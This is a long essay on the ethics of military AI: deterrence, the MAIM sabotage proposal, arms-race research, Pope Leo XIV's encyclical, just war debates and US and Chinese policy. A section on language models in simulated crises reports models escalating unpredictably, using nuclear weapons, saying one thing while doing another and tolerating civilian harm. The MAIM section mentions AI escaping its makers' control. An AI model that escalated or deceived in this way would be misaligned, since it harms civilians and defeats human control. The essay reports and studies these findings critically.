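Suppose Taiwan tells China that if an invasion fleet sets out, thousands of sea drones will sink it. Sinking an invader's warships is ordinary self-defence, so Taiwan would be right both to make the threat and to carry it out. Kavka's puzzle doesn't arise, because it depends on retaliation being wrong, and Taiwan doesn't need to plead a supreme emergency. Strategists call this deterrence by denial because it works by making an attack fail, unlike deterrence by punishment, which works by making the attacker suffer afterwards.

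AI forces could make deterrence more moral if they replaced nuclear weapons in some of their current roles. The bishops thought there was a serious duty to develop non-nuclear defences "as rapidly as possible", so that NATO could stop relying on nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion of Europe. A defender of military AI could cite the bishops to support developing such defences quickly, but not to support skipping tests.

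In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan argues that the United States should plan no nuclear strike on any target that conventional weapons could destroy, and should never target civilians, even if an enemy has attacked American ones. He also argues that threats against an enemy's forces and leaders are more believable than threats to kill its civilians. He describes a secret war game, played by Obama administration officials, in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase. One team responded with a conventional strike on Russian forces, while another fired nuclear weapons at Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the first team had the better strategy.

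But an AI force can threaten more than ships. The ChinaTalk discussion raises the possibility that AI could one day make the oceans "transparent", letting a navy find the submarines that carry an enemy's nuclear missiles. Those submarines could retaliate because they would survive a surprise attack. A country that feared losing them might keep its other missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, or use them early in a crisis. The bishops' objection to first-strike weapons would then apply to software that isn't part of any nuclear weapon. Cyber weapons that could shut down hospitals and water supplies also bring back the problem of threatening civilians. Sagan would rather deter cyberattacks by protecting networks so well that an attack achieves little.

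Leaders can carry out a threat more easily when it doesn't trouble their conscience. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Joseph Nye describes a "usability paradox," in which nuclear weapons deter only if they might be used, but that possibility is also the danger. Horror at nuclear weapons has helped keep leaders from using them since 1945. Sinking a ship with a drone doesn't provoke the same horror, so AI weapons may deter less than nuclear weapons and be used more often.

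### Can a rival see the force and trust its restraint?

A deterrent threat works only if the rival state knows about the force behind it and believes that the force's owner would use it. The rival must also expect to be safe if it holds back, since otherwise it gains nothing by doing so. The owner must therefore keep control of the force, and both sides need time to think before they act.

Intelligence officers from the United States, China and Russia study each other's factory lines, military displays and weapons deals, but Scharre pointed out that rivals can't judge software by looking at it. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, and a separate animated film showed them destroying a missile launcher. The flight was some evidence that the drones could coordinate in clear skies without jamming, but the film was no evidence that they could carry out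 the attack. A more honest demonstration might convince a rival, but it would also help that rival find a defence.

A state that hides its best software gets little deterrence from it. Neither government is deterred if each believes its own swarm would win.

The United States would find it easier to threaten an attack that put no American crews in danger, and a rival might believe the threat for that reason. But putting people in danger can also make a threat believable. Although American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, a president could hardly have ignored their deaths the way he can ignore the loss of a drone. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, explaining that they might have killed 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The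 decision was probably morally right, but a rival could learn from it that attacking drones is fairly safe.

One remedy is to take the choice away from the president. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Michael Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carried weapons programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. If Soviet leaders had known this, they alone would have decided whether there was a war, and that might have made them more cautious.

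Horowitz recognizes that the Soviets might have thought the Americans were bluffing. The Americans would have had to prove that no officer could switch the weapons off, and a sensible navy would never give up that control. The Soviet Union could also have sent ships programmed not to turn back. If both sides had believed each other, neither could have avoided a collision by changing its mind at sea, as the Soviet captains did.

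Control is the condition that AI forces seem least likely to meet. If a weapon might fire at a ship that has stayed behind the line, the Soviet captain is in danger whatever he does, so he has less reason to stay behind it. A fault therefore weakens deterrence as well as causing harm. Sagan adds that deterrence can survive an irrational leader only if other people can slow him down. He reports that James Mattis, as defence secretary, delayed acting on some of Trump's rash military orders. Software won't delay an order unless somebody has built in a delay, and a leader who wants speed will ask for its removal.

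AI could give leaders more time to decide by sorting through warnings faster than people can. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Better software might have recognised the sunlight on clouds that had fooled the satellite. But the minutes saved would have helped only if his superiors had used them to think. If each side uses the extra minutes to prepare a faster strike, both will have less time to decide than before.

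In a wargame for the American research institute RAND, described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game shows that even experienced players can escalate without meaning to, though a single game can't show how often this would happen.

### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

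Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it or escape its makers' control. It would sabotage the project first. Each power can expect this of the others, so none should try to build such a system.

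They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would start by spying on a rival's project. It could then use covert cyberattacks to corrupt a training run, openly attack power stations, and eventually bomb data centres. To keep the standoff stable, they suggested that states agree on the order of these steps, build large data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection. They also wanted the United States to secure its supplies of drones and AI chips, so their plan restrains a bid for dominance but not military AI in general.

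The proposal has some moral appeal because it threatens machines more than people. It also rules out the most dangerous kind of superiority for every country, including the United States, which would have to accept that China might sabotage an American project to prevent it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under MAIM, a state strikes first, at a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, whereas under mutually assured destruction it strikes back after an attack. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had progressed, and that attacks on its data centres could start the war the plan is meant to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised similar doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably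 Won't Work*. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but nobody can say which training run reaches the threshold for sabotage.

The two threats also need very different odds of success to deter. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a nuclear attack but lose 100 if the other side retaliated. It should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above about 9 per cent. If a superintelligence project is also worth 10, but the state would lose only 1 to sabotage because it can repair the damage and start again, it should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above about 91 per cent. A small punishment deters only if it is nearly certain. The saboteur could make the punishment larger by bombing the data centre, but it would then risk a war.

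Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that Cold War red lines were blurred too and that states could still manage the ambiguity. That is true, but the blurred lines led to several crises that might have ended badly.

Sabotage would also need its own moral defence. In the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer still rejected preventive war but allowed some preventive force short of war, such as the no-fly zones and arms embargo imposed on Iraq in the 1990s. He allowed it because such measures lack war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He had in mind regimes that had committed aggression or massacre and might do so again. A cyberattack that spoils a training run might pass his test, if the danger were real and the target's record bad enough. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre would almost certainly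 fail it, because nobody could predict how that power would respond.

### Do arms races lead to war?

If deterrence works as Luckey says, countries that arm against each other should fight less. In an early study of the historical record, published in 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He found that 23 of the 28 disputes in which the two sides had been in an arms race ended in war (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the 71 other disputes (4 per cent).

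Other scholars soon challenged how Wallace coded his cases. He counted each pair of enemies in the two world wars separately, so a few huge wars made up most of his total. He also measured an arms race by multiplying the growth rates of the two states' military spending. One state arming quickly could therefore produce a high score even if its rival was arming slowly.

In 1983 Paul Diehl repeated the test, but merged the linked disputes and counted a race only if both sides had raised their military spending by about 8 per cent a year for three years. He found such build-ups in 12 of 86 disputes, and 3 of those 12 led to war (25 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (about 14 per cent). With so few cases, the gap could easily be due to chance. Since 10 of the 13 wars began without a mutual build-up, avoiding arms races does not guarantee peace.

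Susan Sample later compared these methods and found that mutual build-ups made war more likely before 1945, but not among major powers afterwards. Nuclear weapons may explain the change. If they do, this would be evidence for nuclear deterrence, which the three great powers already have.

All these studies start with disputes, which makes them a poor test of Luckey's claim. If a country arms so well that its rival never starts a dispute, the data omit one of deterrence's best successes. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to correct this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, published in 2005. They began with pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals between 1816 and 1993, and identified their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely both to have disputes and to go to war, which is the most direct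 evidence against the idea that arming generally keeps the peace.

A correlation between arms races and war doesn't prove that the races cause the wars, because states also arm when they already expect a war. Suppose there are 100 hostile pairs of states, 80 of them in arms races, and 100 less hostile pairs, 10 of them in arms races. The hostile pairs go to war 30 per cent of the time and the less hostile pairs 2 per cent, whether or not they race. About 27 per cent of all the racing pairs will then go to war, compared with 7 per cent of the others, even though racing has no effect on the risk of war.

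Gibler and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only rivals, but some rivals hate each other more than others. In 2011 Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races are linked to war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry. A long rivalry may make an arms race more dangerous, or it may cause both the race and the war.

None of this research isolates military AI. The scholars measured total military spending or the number of soldiers, so a country that replaced soldiers with software might not seem to be arming in their data.

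### Language models in simulated crises

No war between AI forces has happened yet, so some researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In early 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight simulated nations, all run by the same model, choose from 27 actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting situations. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to arm against each other. A few used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base gave as its reason "We have it! Let's use it!", a line that Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* wrongly attributes to GPT-4. GPT-4-Base lacked the safety training that the public model had received, so its answer is little evidence of how a system that an army would choose would behave.

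Drinkall found that models grew more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on. The study focused on software that suggests plans because the Pentagon has begun buying it. The Thunderforge programme, for example, is meant to draft plans for American commands in Europe and the Pacific and test them in simulated wars, with humans overseeing it.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in a study published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and each could announce one thing and do another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. Threats provoked the opponent more often than they made it back down, and the conflict sped up when both sides had made their threats believable. If people behaved this way, the results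 would be strong evidence against Luckey's theory.

People may not escalate as the models did in these games. The models had no cities to lose and no colleagues to restrain them, and much of the writing about nuclear crises they were trained on is fiction or strategy in which somebody escalates. The results also depend on the rules, since a game that offers many ways to escalate and rewards winning will produce more escalation than one in which the players have voters and allies.

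Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by giving 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and having models simulate the experts' responses. People and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' responses. The simulations are good evidence that an army should not let such a model run a crisis, but weak evidence about whether human leaders with AI weapons under their command would deter each other.

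### What a defender of deterrence can claim

The historical record doesn't support the general claim that arming prevents war, or prove the opposite, so anyone defending AI forces as a deterrent has to argue from particular cases. Taiwan's sea drones are a good example. China has said that it may use force, and its fleet would have to cross open water, so drones that could sink the fleet would make an invasion less likely to succeed. The drones would be of little use for invading China, which limits how much they should alarm Beijing. Taiwan could demonstrate them in exercises without revealing their software, and keep its officers in charge of when the drones fire.

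This argument justifies enough drones to defeat the fleet. It doesn't justify superiority over China. Taiwan could never achieve that, and for the United States it might include the ability to hunt Chinese nuclear submarines. The argument also doesn't justify fielding the drones before they work, since failures in an exercise would encourage an attack. If an invasion seemed close, Taiwan might accept more faults, but the most serious faults would be those that could sink a passing ferry or start the war by accident.

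Deterrence also does not require a state to refuse limits. A ban on machines that retaliate automatically would still allow the sea drones, as long as an officer decides when to launch them. If Washington doubted that Beijing would agree to such a ban, it could follow the bishops' advice and take a limited step for a fixed period, with no obligation to continue unless Beijing responded. President Kennedy did this in 1963 when he announced that the United States would stop some of its nuclear tests. The next month Nikita Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban, which became a treaty.

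## Why do Pope Leo XIV and other critics reject the realist case?

In his speech announcing the pause in nuclear tests, Kennedy called the idea that peace is impossible a "dangerous, defeatist belief", because it led people to conclude that war was inevitable. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo XIV makes a similar criticism of political realists and extends it to the AI race.

*Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, a papal letter that ranks among the highest forms of Catholic teaching. Leo addressed it to everyone of goodwill, not only Catholics. Much of it concerns work, schools and truth in public life, but the last chapter is about war.

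### What Leo asks for

Leo wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means both taking it out of weapons and freeing it from the competition among states and companies to dominate through ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets. He also wants to discredit the assumption that technical power gives its owner a right to govern. This counts against anyone seeking superiority. Leo describes a clash between powers that want to keep their supremacy and powers that want to seize it, and he doesn't suggest that either would use it well. Amodei could reply that he never claimed democracies have a right to govern anyone, only that somebody will lead and that it should not be a tyranny.

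Leo argues that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and so undermine the rule that force must be a last resort. He rejects the hope, which Arkin shares, that machines might make more consistent moral choices than soldiers. He believes moral judgement requires a conscience and the ability to recognise another person, and that nobody may therefore hand "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to a machine.

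Pope Leo XIV gives three criteria for judging military AI. People must be able to identify who is responsible, from the designers to the officers who use the system. Decision-makers must have time for moral judgement, so speed can't be the highest priority. And the technology must protect civilians and tell them apart from fighters.

From these he derives three requirements: investigators must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, a responsible human being must keep effective control of lethal force, and states must agree on a common framework to curb the race and protect civilians. The bombing of the school in Minab shows how hard these requirements are to meet. Investigators traced the error to an old database entry, but the strikes that day came too fast to leave much time for the judgement Leo has in mind, even if a person approved each one.

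### How expecting war can bring it about

The realism that Leo calls false is the belief that war is an inevitable part of human nature. He thinks this belief does harm, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Leaders and citizens come to believe that war will happen whatever they do.
2. They stop looking for ways to keep the peace and ask how and when to fight.
3. They buy weapons and speak of their rivals as enemies.
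4. The rivals take fright and do the same.
5. War becomes more likely and, if it comes, seems to prove the belief right.

The fourth step is the security dilemma. Leo comes close to stating it when he warns that a state can quickly use what it builds for defence to attack. He adds that AI turns defence into "threat prediction". A commander whose software forecasts an attack has a reason to strike first, and if he does, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

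Some historical evidence suggests that expecting a war can make it more likely. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that he thought war was unavoidable, and "the sooner the better". A general who believes this has a reason to start the war when conditions favor his side. Historians disagree about how much that meeting contributed to the war of 1914. The Cold War is evidence on the other side, because many people in both camps expected and armed for a third world war that never happened. Realists can say that the weapons prevented it. But that answer makes the forecast of war very hard to refute, because realists can then treat either war or peace as confirming their view.

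The argument's importance depends on how much expecting war raises the chance of it. Suppose the chance of war in the next decade is 10 per cent, plus half of whatever chance the rival governments believe in. The chance is then 10 per cent if they expect no war and 60 per cent if they think war is certain, so their certainty is mistaken but makes war six times as likely. If the belief adds only a twentieth of its value instead of half, governments that think war is certain face a 15 per cent chance of it, and giving up the belief would lower this only to 10. Nobody has measured the real effect, and in both examples some danger remains even when everybody expects peace.

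Few academic realists hold the belief described in the first step. Mearsheimer, who opposed the invasion of Iraq, doesn't think every war is inevitable. Leo recommends a "healthy realism", which means first identifying interests, fears and the balance of power, then pursuing patient negotiation and "verifiable guarantees". Morgenthau could have accepted most of that, and so could Glaser. Niebuhr doubted that appeals to conscience would restrain nations, but he wanted nations to restrain one another.

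Leo's criticism therefore applies better to officials who treat preparation for war as a complete policy. It also applies to offensive realists, who think talks can't remove the reasons great powers have to fear each other. Leo thinks they can, so he and the offensive realists disagree about how states behave.

### Which claims depend on faith?

Many of Leo's claims can be checked without sharing his faith. He says that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war, that arms makers profit from conflicts and help fuel them, and that military spending takes money from hospitals and schools. He also says it is a mistake to think security requires nuclear deterrence, and that this mistake has contributed to a new arms race.

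Leo's claim about deterrence does not by itself show that states should give up nuclear weapons. A country might be able to live safely without them and still be somewhat safer with them, so he would also need to show that the dangers of keeping them outweigh that added safety. He does point out that deterrence is more fragile now than in the Cold War, because there are more armed powers and groups and more ways to attack.

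Other claims are theological. Leo holds that every person has equal dignity as an image of God, and that Christians need not see history as fated, because Christ rose from the dead. He contrasts the builders of the Tower of Babel, who trusted in their own power, with the families who each rebuilt a section of Jerusalem's walls. People who don't share his faith may find the comparison apt, but it gives them no evidence that cooperation will work.

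Pope Leo says peace is "always possible" and calls it the fruit of justice and charity. If every government practised both, there would presumably be few wars, but no government can make its neighbours just. A leader who fears an invasion has to know whether peace is possible given what the neighbour will probably do, and can't learn that from faith in God.

People can accept Leo's practical demands without his theology. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) welcomes the encyclical and notes that Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups jointly called for action against "killer robots" in 2023. But not all religious leaders oppose the build-up. Cusimano Love (2026) points out in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* that the Russian Orthodox Church blesses its country's nuclear weapons.

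### Did Leo abandon just war theory?

The most disputed sentence in the encyclical is about just war theory. Leo writes that people have too often used the theory to justify any kind of war, and that it is "now outdated". He adds that this is "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

Pope Leo XIV was writing during an argument with the American government. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Leo said that God is never on the side of those who launch bombs. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, answered by citing just war theory. Winright (2026) complains in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* that neither of them applied its principles. Vance also suggested that the pope should "be careful" when discussing theology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

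Twelve days after he published the encyclical, Leo told reporters that the war with Iran was not a just war. OPB's *Pope Leo says war with Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026) reports that he also said just war theory comes from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons. So he was still using the theory to condemn a war after calling it outdated.

Cusimano Love, who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, thinks that Leo narrowed the just war tradition without abolishing it, and that he still allows a country to defend itself as Ukraine does. Just war thinking arose centuries after Jesus, to limit violence. She says most of the Church follows a different tradition, called just peace. It always aims to prevent conflict, end it and build peace, through methods such as truth-telling, reconciliation and giving more people a part in rebuilding their communities.

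The theologian Anna Rowlands, who took part in the launch of the encyclical, told Catholic News Service in *Encyclical* (2026) that Leo wants something like "just war theory plus", which would keep the old criteria and add others for fast, impersonal weapons. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who thinks Leo is calling just war principles outdated only when they are used for anything beyond strict defence.

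Some defenders of just war theory are less forgiving. A critic in the magazine Providence (2026) argues that official teaching has undergone a real change, beginning when Pope Francis wrote that the Church no longer upholds Augustine's concept of just war. Catholic Culture's *No, the just-war tradition is not ‘outdated’* rejects the word "outdated" but would have accepted "updated". Winright repeats the Jesuit John Courtney Murray's remark that the Ten Commandments don't lose their force when people break them. The historian John Rist, quoted in The Week's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?*, says that fighting is sometimes "necessary and therefore just" and warns against appeasing the wicked.

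The milder reading fits the text better. Leo still allows self-defence in the same sentence where he calls just war theory outdated, and a few paragraphs later he relies on last resort, proportionality and the protection of civilians. But his critics are right that "outdated" was a damaging word. When a vice president appeals to just war theory, the best reply is to ask him whether the war was a last resort and whether its benefits outweighed the deaths. He can ignore those questions more easily if the pope has said the theory behind them no longer applies.

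The Church hasn't settled the matter. In June the cardinals discussed replacing the language of "just war" with "proportional defense", the National Catholic Reporter reported. Leo closed their meeting by asking for more work on self-defence, according to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Closes Consistory*.

### When "responsible" only means "lawful"

In *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his faith and his profession as on opposite sides of a moral battlefield. Many people who feel such a conflict hope that "responsible AI" will resolve it, but Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the phrase may help them avoid facing it. She argues this without appealing to religion.

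In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) says that armed forces, engineers and scholars have done important work to build responsibility into the design of weapons. But she says this work mostly concerns whether a system complies with the laws of war, and that a lawful act can still be wrong. She traces "responsibility" to a Latin verb for making a pledge, and takes it to mean answering to other people, including those whom the weapon may kill. She argues that, besides asking how to make weapons lawful, we should ask whether what we are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

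Suppose an army uses better software to carry out 400 strikes a year instead of 100. Schwarz wants someone to ask why the army now makes four times as many strikes, and whether the enemy will buy the same software and do likewise. Lawyers might review every strike and find each one lawful without having to ask either question.

The introduction to a Carnegie Council podcast with Schwarz extends the criticism to the people who sell the weapons. Executives and investors say the race will preserve democracy, but their industry relies on continuing conflict to test and improve its products. This is a fair warning about incentives, and the war in Ukraine has certainly taught drone makers a great deal. But the incentive doesn't show that the makers cause wars or that Ukrainians were wrong to buy from them.

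*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter published by a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, disputes the idea that AI needs a new ethics. It treats AI as the latest of many weapons, from long-range artillery to guided missiles, that let soldiers kill from further away, and holds that the moral rules stay the same. Schwarz can accept this, because the old rules also required leaders to think about consequences, and she objects that legal checks are crowding out that thinking.

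Her charge doesn't fit every supporter of responsible military AI. Regan and Davidovic, for example, want states to test their weapons and avoid alarming their rivals, so they do consider whether preparation makes war more likely. Realists can also use her question to argue against restraint, because not building a weapon will sometimes lead to more violence.

### The case for staying armed

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Mearsheimer had argued the year before that Ukraine should keep the weapons because it might need them against Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukrainian soldiers with missiles, artillery and drones stopped the Russian army outside Kyiv. Dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness, which Leo calls far more effective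 tools than war, could not have stopped it.

Dialogue also requires a willing partner. When Leo spoke to reporters about Ukraine in June 2026, Vladimir Putin had recently refused to meet the Ukrainian president. Talks can also fail when they do take place, as they did when the leaders of Melos met Athenian envoys before Athens conquered the island.

Leo's main argument is that expecting war can help cause it. Realists can reply that expecting peace can also help cause war. A government that trusts a conquering neighbour may neglect its defences, and the neighbour may attack because they are weak. Britain made a mistake of this kind with Hitler. Weber would say that a leader who disarms in a world with such neighbours is responsible for the invasion that follows, however much she loved peace.

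This is a decisive argument against a threatened state disarming completely on its own. It is much weaker against Leo, who doesn't ask any state to do that. Angelus News' *In the face of war, there is no room for resignation* reports that in November 2026 he repeated that governments cannot be denied the right to legitimate defence, and also called the arms race a trap. Ukraine's experience is also a poor guide for the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and an ocean between them. And Ukraine's army didn't deter Russia in 2022, though it saved the country afterwards. Keeping the nuclear weapons might have deterred Russia, but Moscow controlled the launch codes, so it is unclear whether Ukraine could have used them.

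The realists do expose a gap in the encyclical, which doesn't explain how much preparation for conflict is enough, or when it becomes part of the race Leo condemns. Leo criticizes false realists for saying that it is irresponsible not to prepare, but a country that has the right to defend itself has to prepare. As Fabre argued with the example of the drowning child, a rescuer must learn to swim before the emergency.

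### How much military AI does self-defence allow?

Leo's exception must allow some military AI, because he grants that AI can improve the protection of civilians. A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter guesses that he was thinking of the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down Russian drones headed for its cities. These interceptors are the easiest to justify, because they are defensive and nobody is aboard the drones they destroy.

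Leo's position on a ship's automatic missile defence is less clear. Taken literally, his ban on irreversible decisions by machines forbids the automatic mode, because destroying a missile is irreversible. Without that mode, the crew would probably lose the ship in a large attack. But when Leo later requires human control, he mentions only *lethal* force. If the ban is meant to protect human life, the crew may use the automatic mode where aircraft with people aboard are unlikely to pass.

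Targeting software like Maven could be acceptable if officers can trace its advice and have time to question it. Taiwan's sea drones might also be acceptable if an officer decides when to attack, since they would be used against an invasion fleet. Whether the United States could build drones to help Taiwan is less clear, because it would be defending someone else, which is not self-defence "in the strictest sense". Winright recalls that Pope John Paul II thought it could be obligatory to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population, once other means have failed. If Leo still accepts that teaching, his exception for self-defence is broader than his wording suggests.

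The exception doesn't cover a swarm that chooses which people to kill, even for a country under invasion, and this is the most serious drawback of Leo's position. At the front in Ukraine, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that picks its own targets may be the only kind that gets through. An army could keep much of the benefit by having the pilot choose the target and letting software steer the last stretch. But in some attacks the pilot will have no signal at all, and Leo's rule would then require Ukrainians to give up a weapon that might save their own soldiers.

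Self-defence also does not justify seeking supremacy, refusing to negotiate limits, or fielding a weapon before anyone can trust it to spare civilians. In a position paper of 19 November 2026, reported in Angelus News' *Holy See to UN weapons conference*, the Vatican asked states to work towards a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and to stop developing them in the meantime. Ukraine could hardly stop while Russia continued, so the moratorium would have to bind both. It would also need the "verifiable guarantees" that Leo's healthy realism requires, which are hard to get for software.

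## How do these arguments shape what governments do?

Two days after the Vatican asked for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, diplomats in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on rules that may not be binding. About 100 governments wanted a treaty, but the United States and Russia opposed it, and either could block it. Officials seldom cite Morgenthau or Walzer when they make such decisions, but they use the same arguments, often in a sentence or two, and their orders show which ones they rely on.

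### Speed before testing

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a six-page memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to pursue "Military AI Dominance". The department issued two related memoranda the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), calls the three a "wartime-speed agenda".

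Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that the department should treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. He also doesn't estimate the risks of delay or imperfect alignment.

Hegseth's claim that waiting does more harm than mistakes can hardly hold for everything the strategy covers. The strategy includes chatbots for three million soldiers and civilian staff, and also software agents that help to run a battle, up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A chatbot's mistake about a travel rule may mean that someone has to refile a form, and waiting six months for a better chatbot may well do more harm than such mistakes. But people can die if an agent misidentifies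 a building. The claim is plausible for much office software, but Hegseth would have to defend it separately for each weapon.

Several of Hegseth's orders limit testing. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers, and he sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every three months and a thorough test takes four. An army could not finish testing each model before the next came out, so it would have to skip some releases or some tests. Hegseth also orders officials to measure how quickly programmes deploy, how much people use them and what they add to missions, but he does not require them to measure mistaken targets or harm to civilians.

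Most of the moral arguments for military AI appear in Hegseth's memorandum. He quotes President Trump's order that America should keep its global dominance in AI "to promote human flourishing", which assumes that America is the better side to lead. One project in the memorandum would change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". That may undermine deterrence, because a rival under constant pressure has less reason to believe that holding back will keep it safe.

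Hegseth relies most on the necessity argument. Governments usually say they must hurry because they are behind, but he says the United States must "build on its lead". The Pentagon officials who watched the drones in Beijing thought their country was behind. If being ahead and being behind are both reasons to speed up, then intelligence about which country is ahead can never give the Pentagon a reason to slow down.

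He also tells officials to settle questions of risk "as if we were at war". A country under bombardment, such as Ukraine, can justify shortcuts that others can't. But the United States was not under attack in January, and American and Israeli forces started the war with Iran seven weeks later.

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's memorandum sets two rules for buying software. AI models must be free of ideological "tuning", and suppliers may not restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Morgenthau meant something different by realism, since he wanted leaders to compare the consequences of each alternative.

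The change affects who makes decisions as well as how fast they are made. Annett and Giordano's article *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, argues that rapid adoption of AI, including the plan to put the commercial model Grok on classified networks, amounts to "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

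The main American safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which Scharre's team first wrote in 2012. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing, and weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many new types before development and again before fielding. A ship's automatic missile defence is exempt from this review because a crew supervises it, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

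Hegseth doesn't mention the directive in his strategy, but he orders officials to bring "all existing AI policy guidance" into line with the strategy. Because the directive is the department's own policy, his new board could presumably waive parts of it. A defense secretary can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

The directive comes close to what Regan and Davidovic ask for, since it requires testing and review before weapons are fielded, but the officials it restrains can lift it. A Chinese planner can learn little from it about how carefully the Americans will test a swarm next year, because it may not be in force by then. If Congress required the reviews by law, Americans would have firmer protection from their own government's haste, and Beijing would have slightly better evidence of how the weapons will behave.

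### China's narrow ban

China, unlike the United States, says it wants a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. In 2018 its diplomats in Geneva described such a weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon like that, and one with an off switch wouldn't fit the description. China also said it wanted to ban the use of these weapons, but didn't propose banning their development.

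Critics see a gap between this position and China's own programmes. The drone swarm that American officials say China is developing would remain lawful if an officer could recall it. In testimony to the commission that advises Congress on China, Stokes (2024) said that Beijing gives AI a central role in building up its military power, but he also described obstacles that could keep its forces from reaching their aims. Outsiders can't easily measure the gap. Kania found that weapons Chinese developers advertise as "autonomous" often build on older work on drones and missiles, and that their sophistication is difficult to judge.

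The Chinese government defends its position by appealing to equal security, the principle that no state should protect itself by endangering others. That principle would justify a much broader ban than the one Chinese diplomats described. But a proposal can be good even if the government making it is insincere.

The United States could test China's sincerity by accepting the ban on weapons that nobody can stop, which would require neither side to give up anything it wants, and then proposing to extend it to weapons that choose human targets but can be switched off. If China refused, it would show that it mainly wanted a ban that leaves its own programmes alone, and if it agreed, the United States would have to explain its own refusal.

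### Summits and votes

At the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

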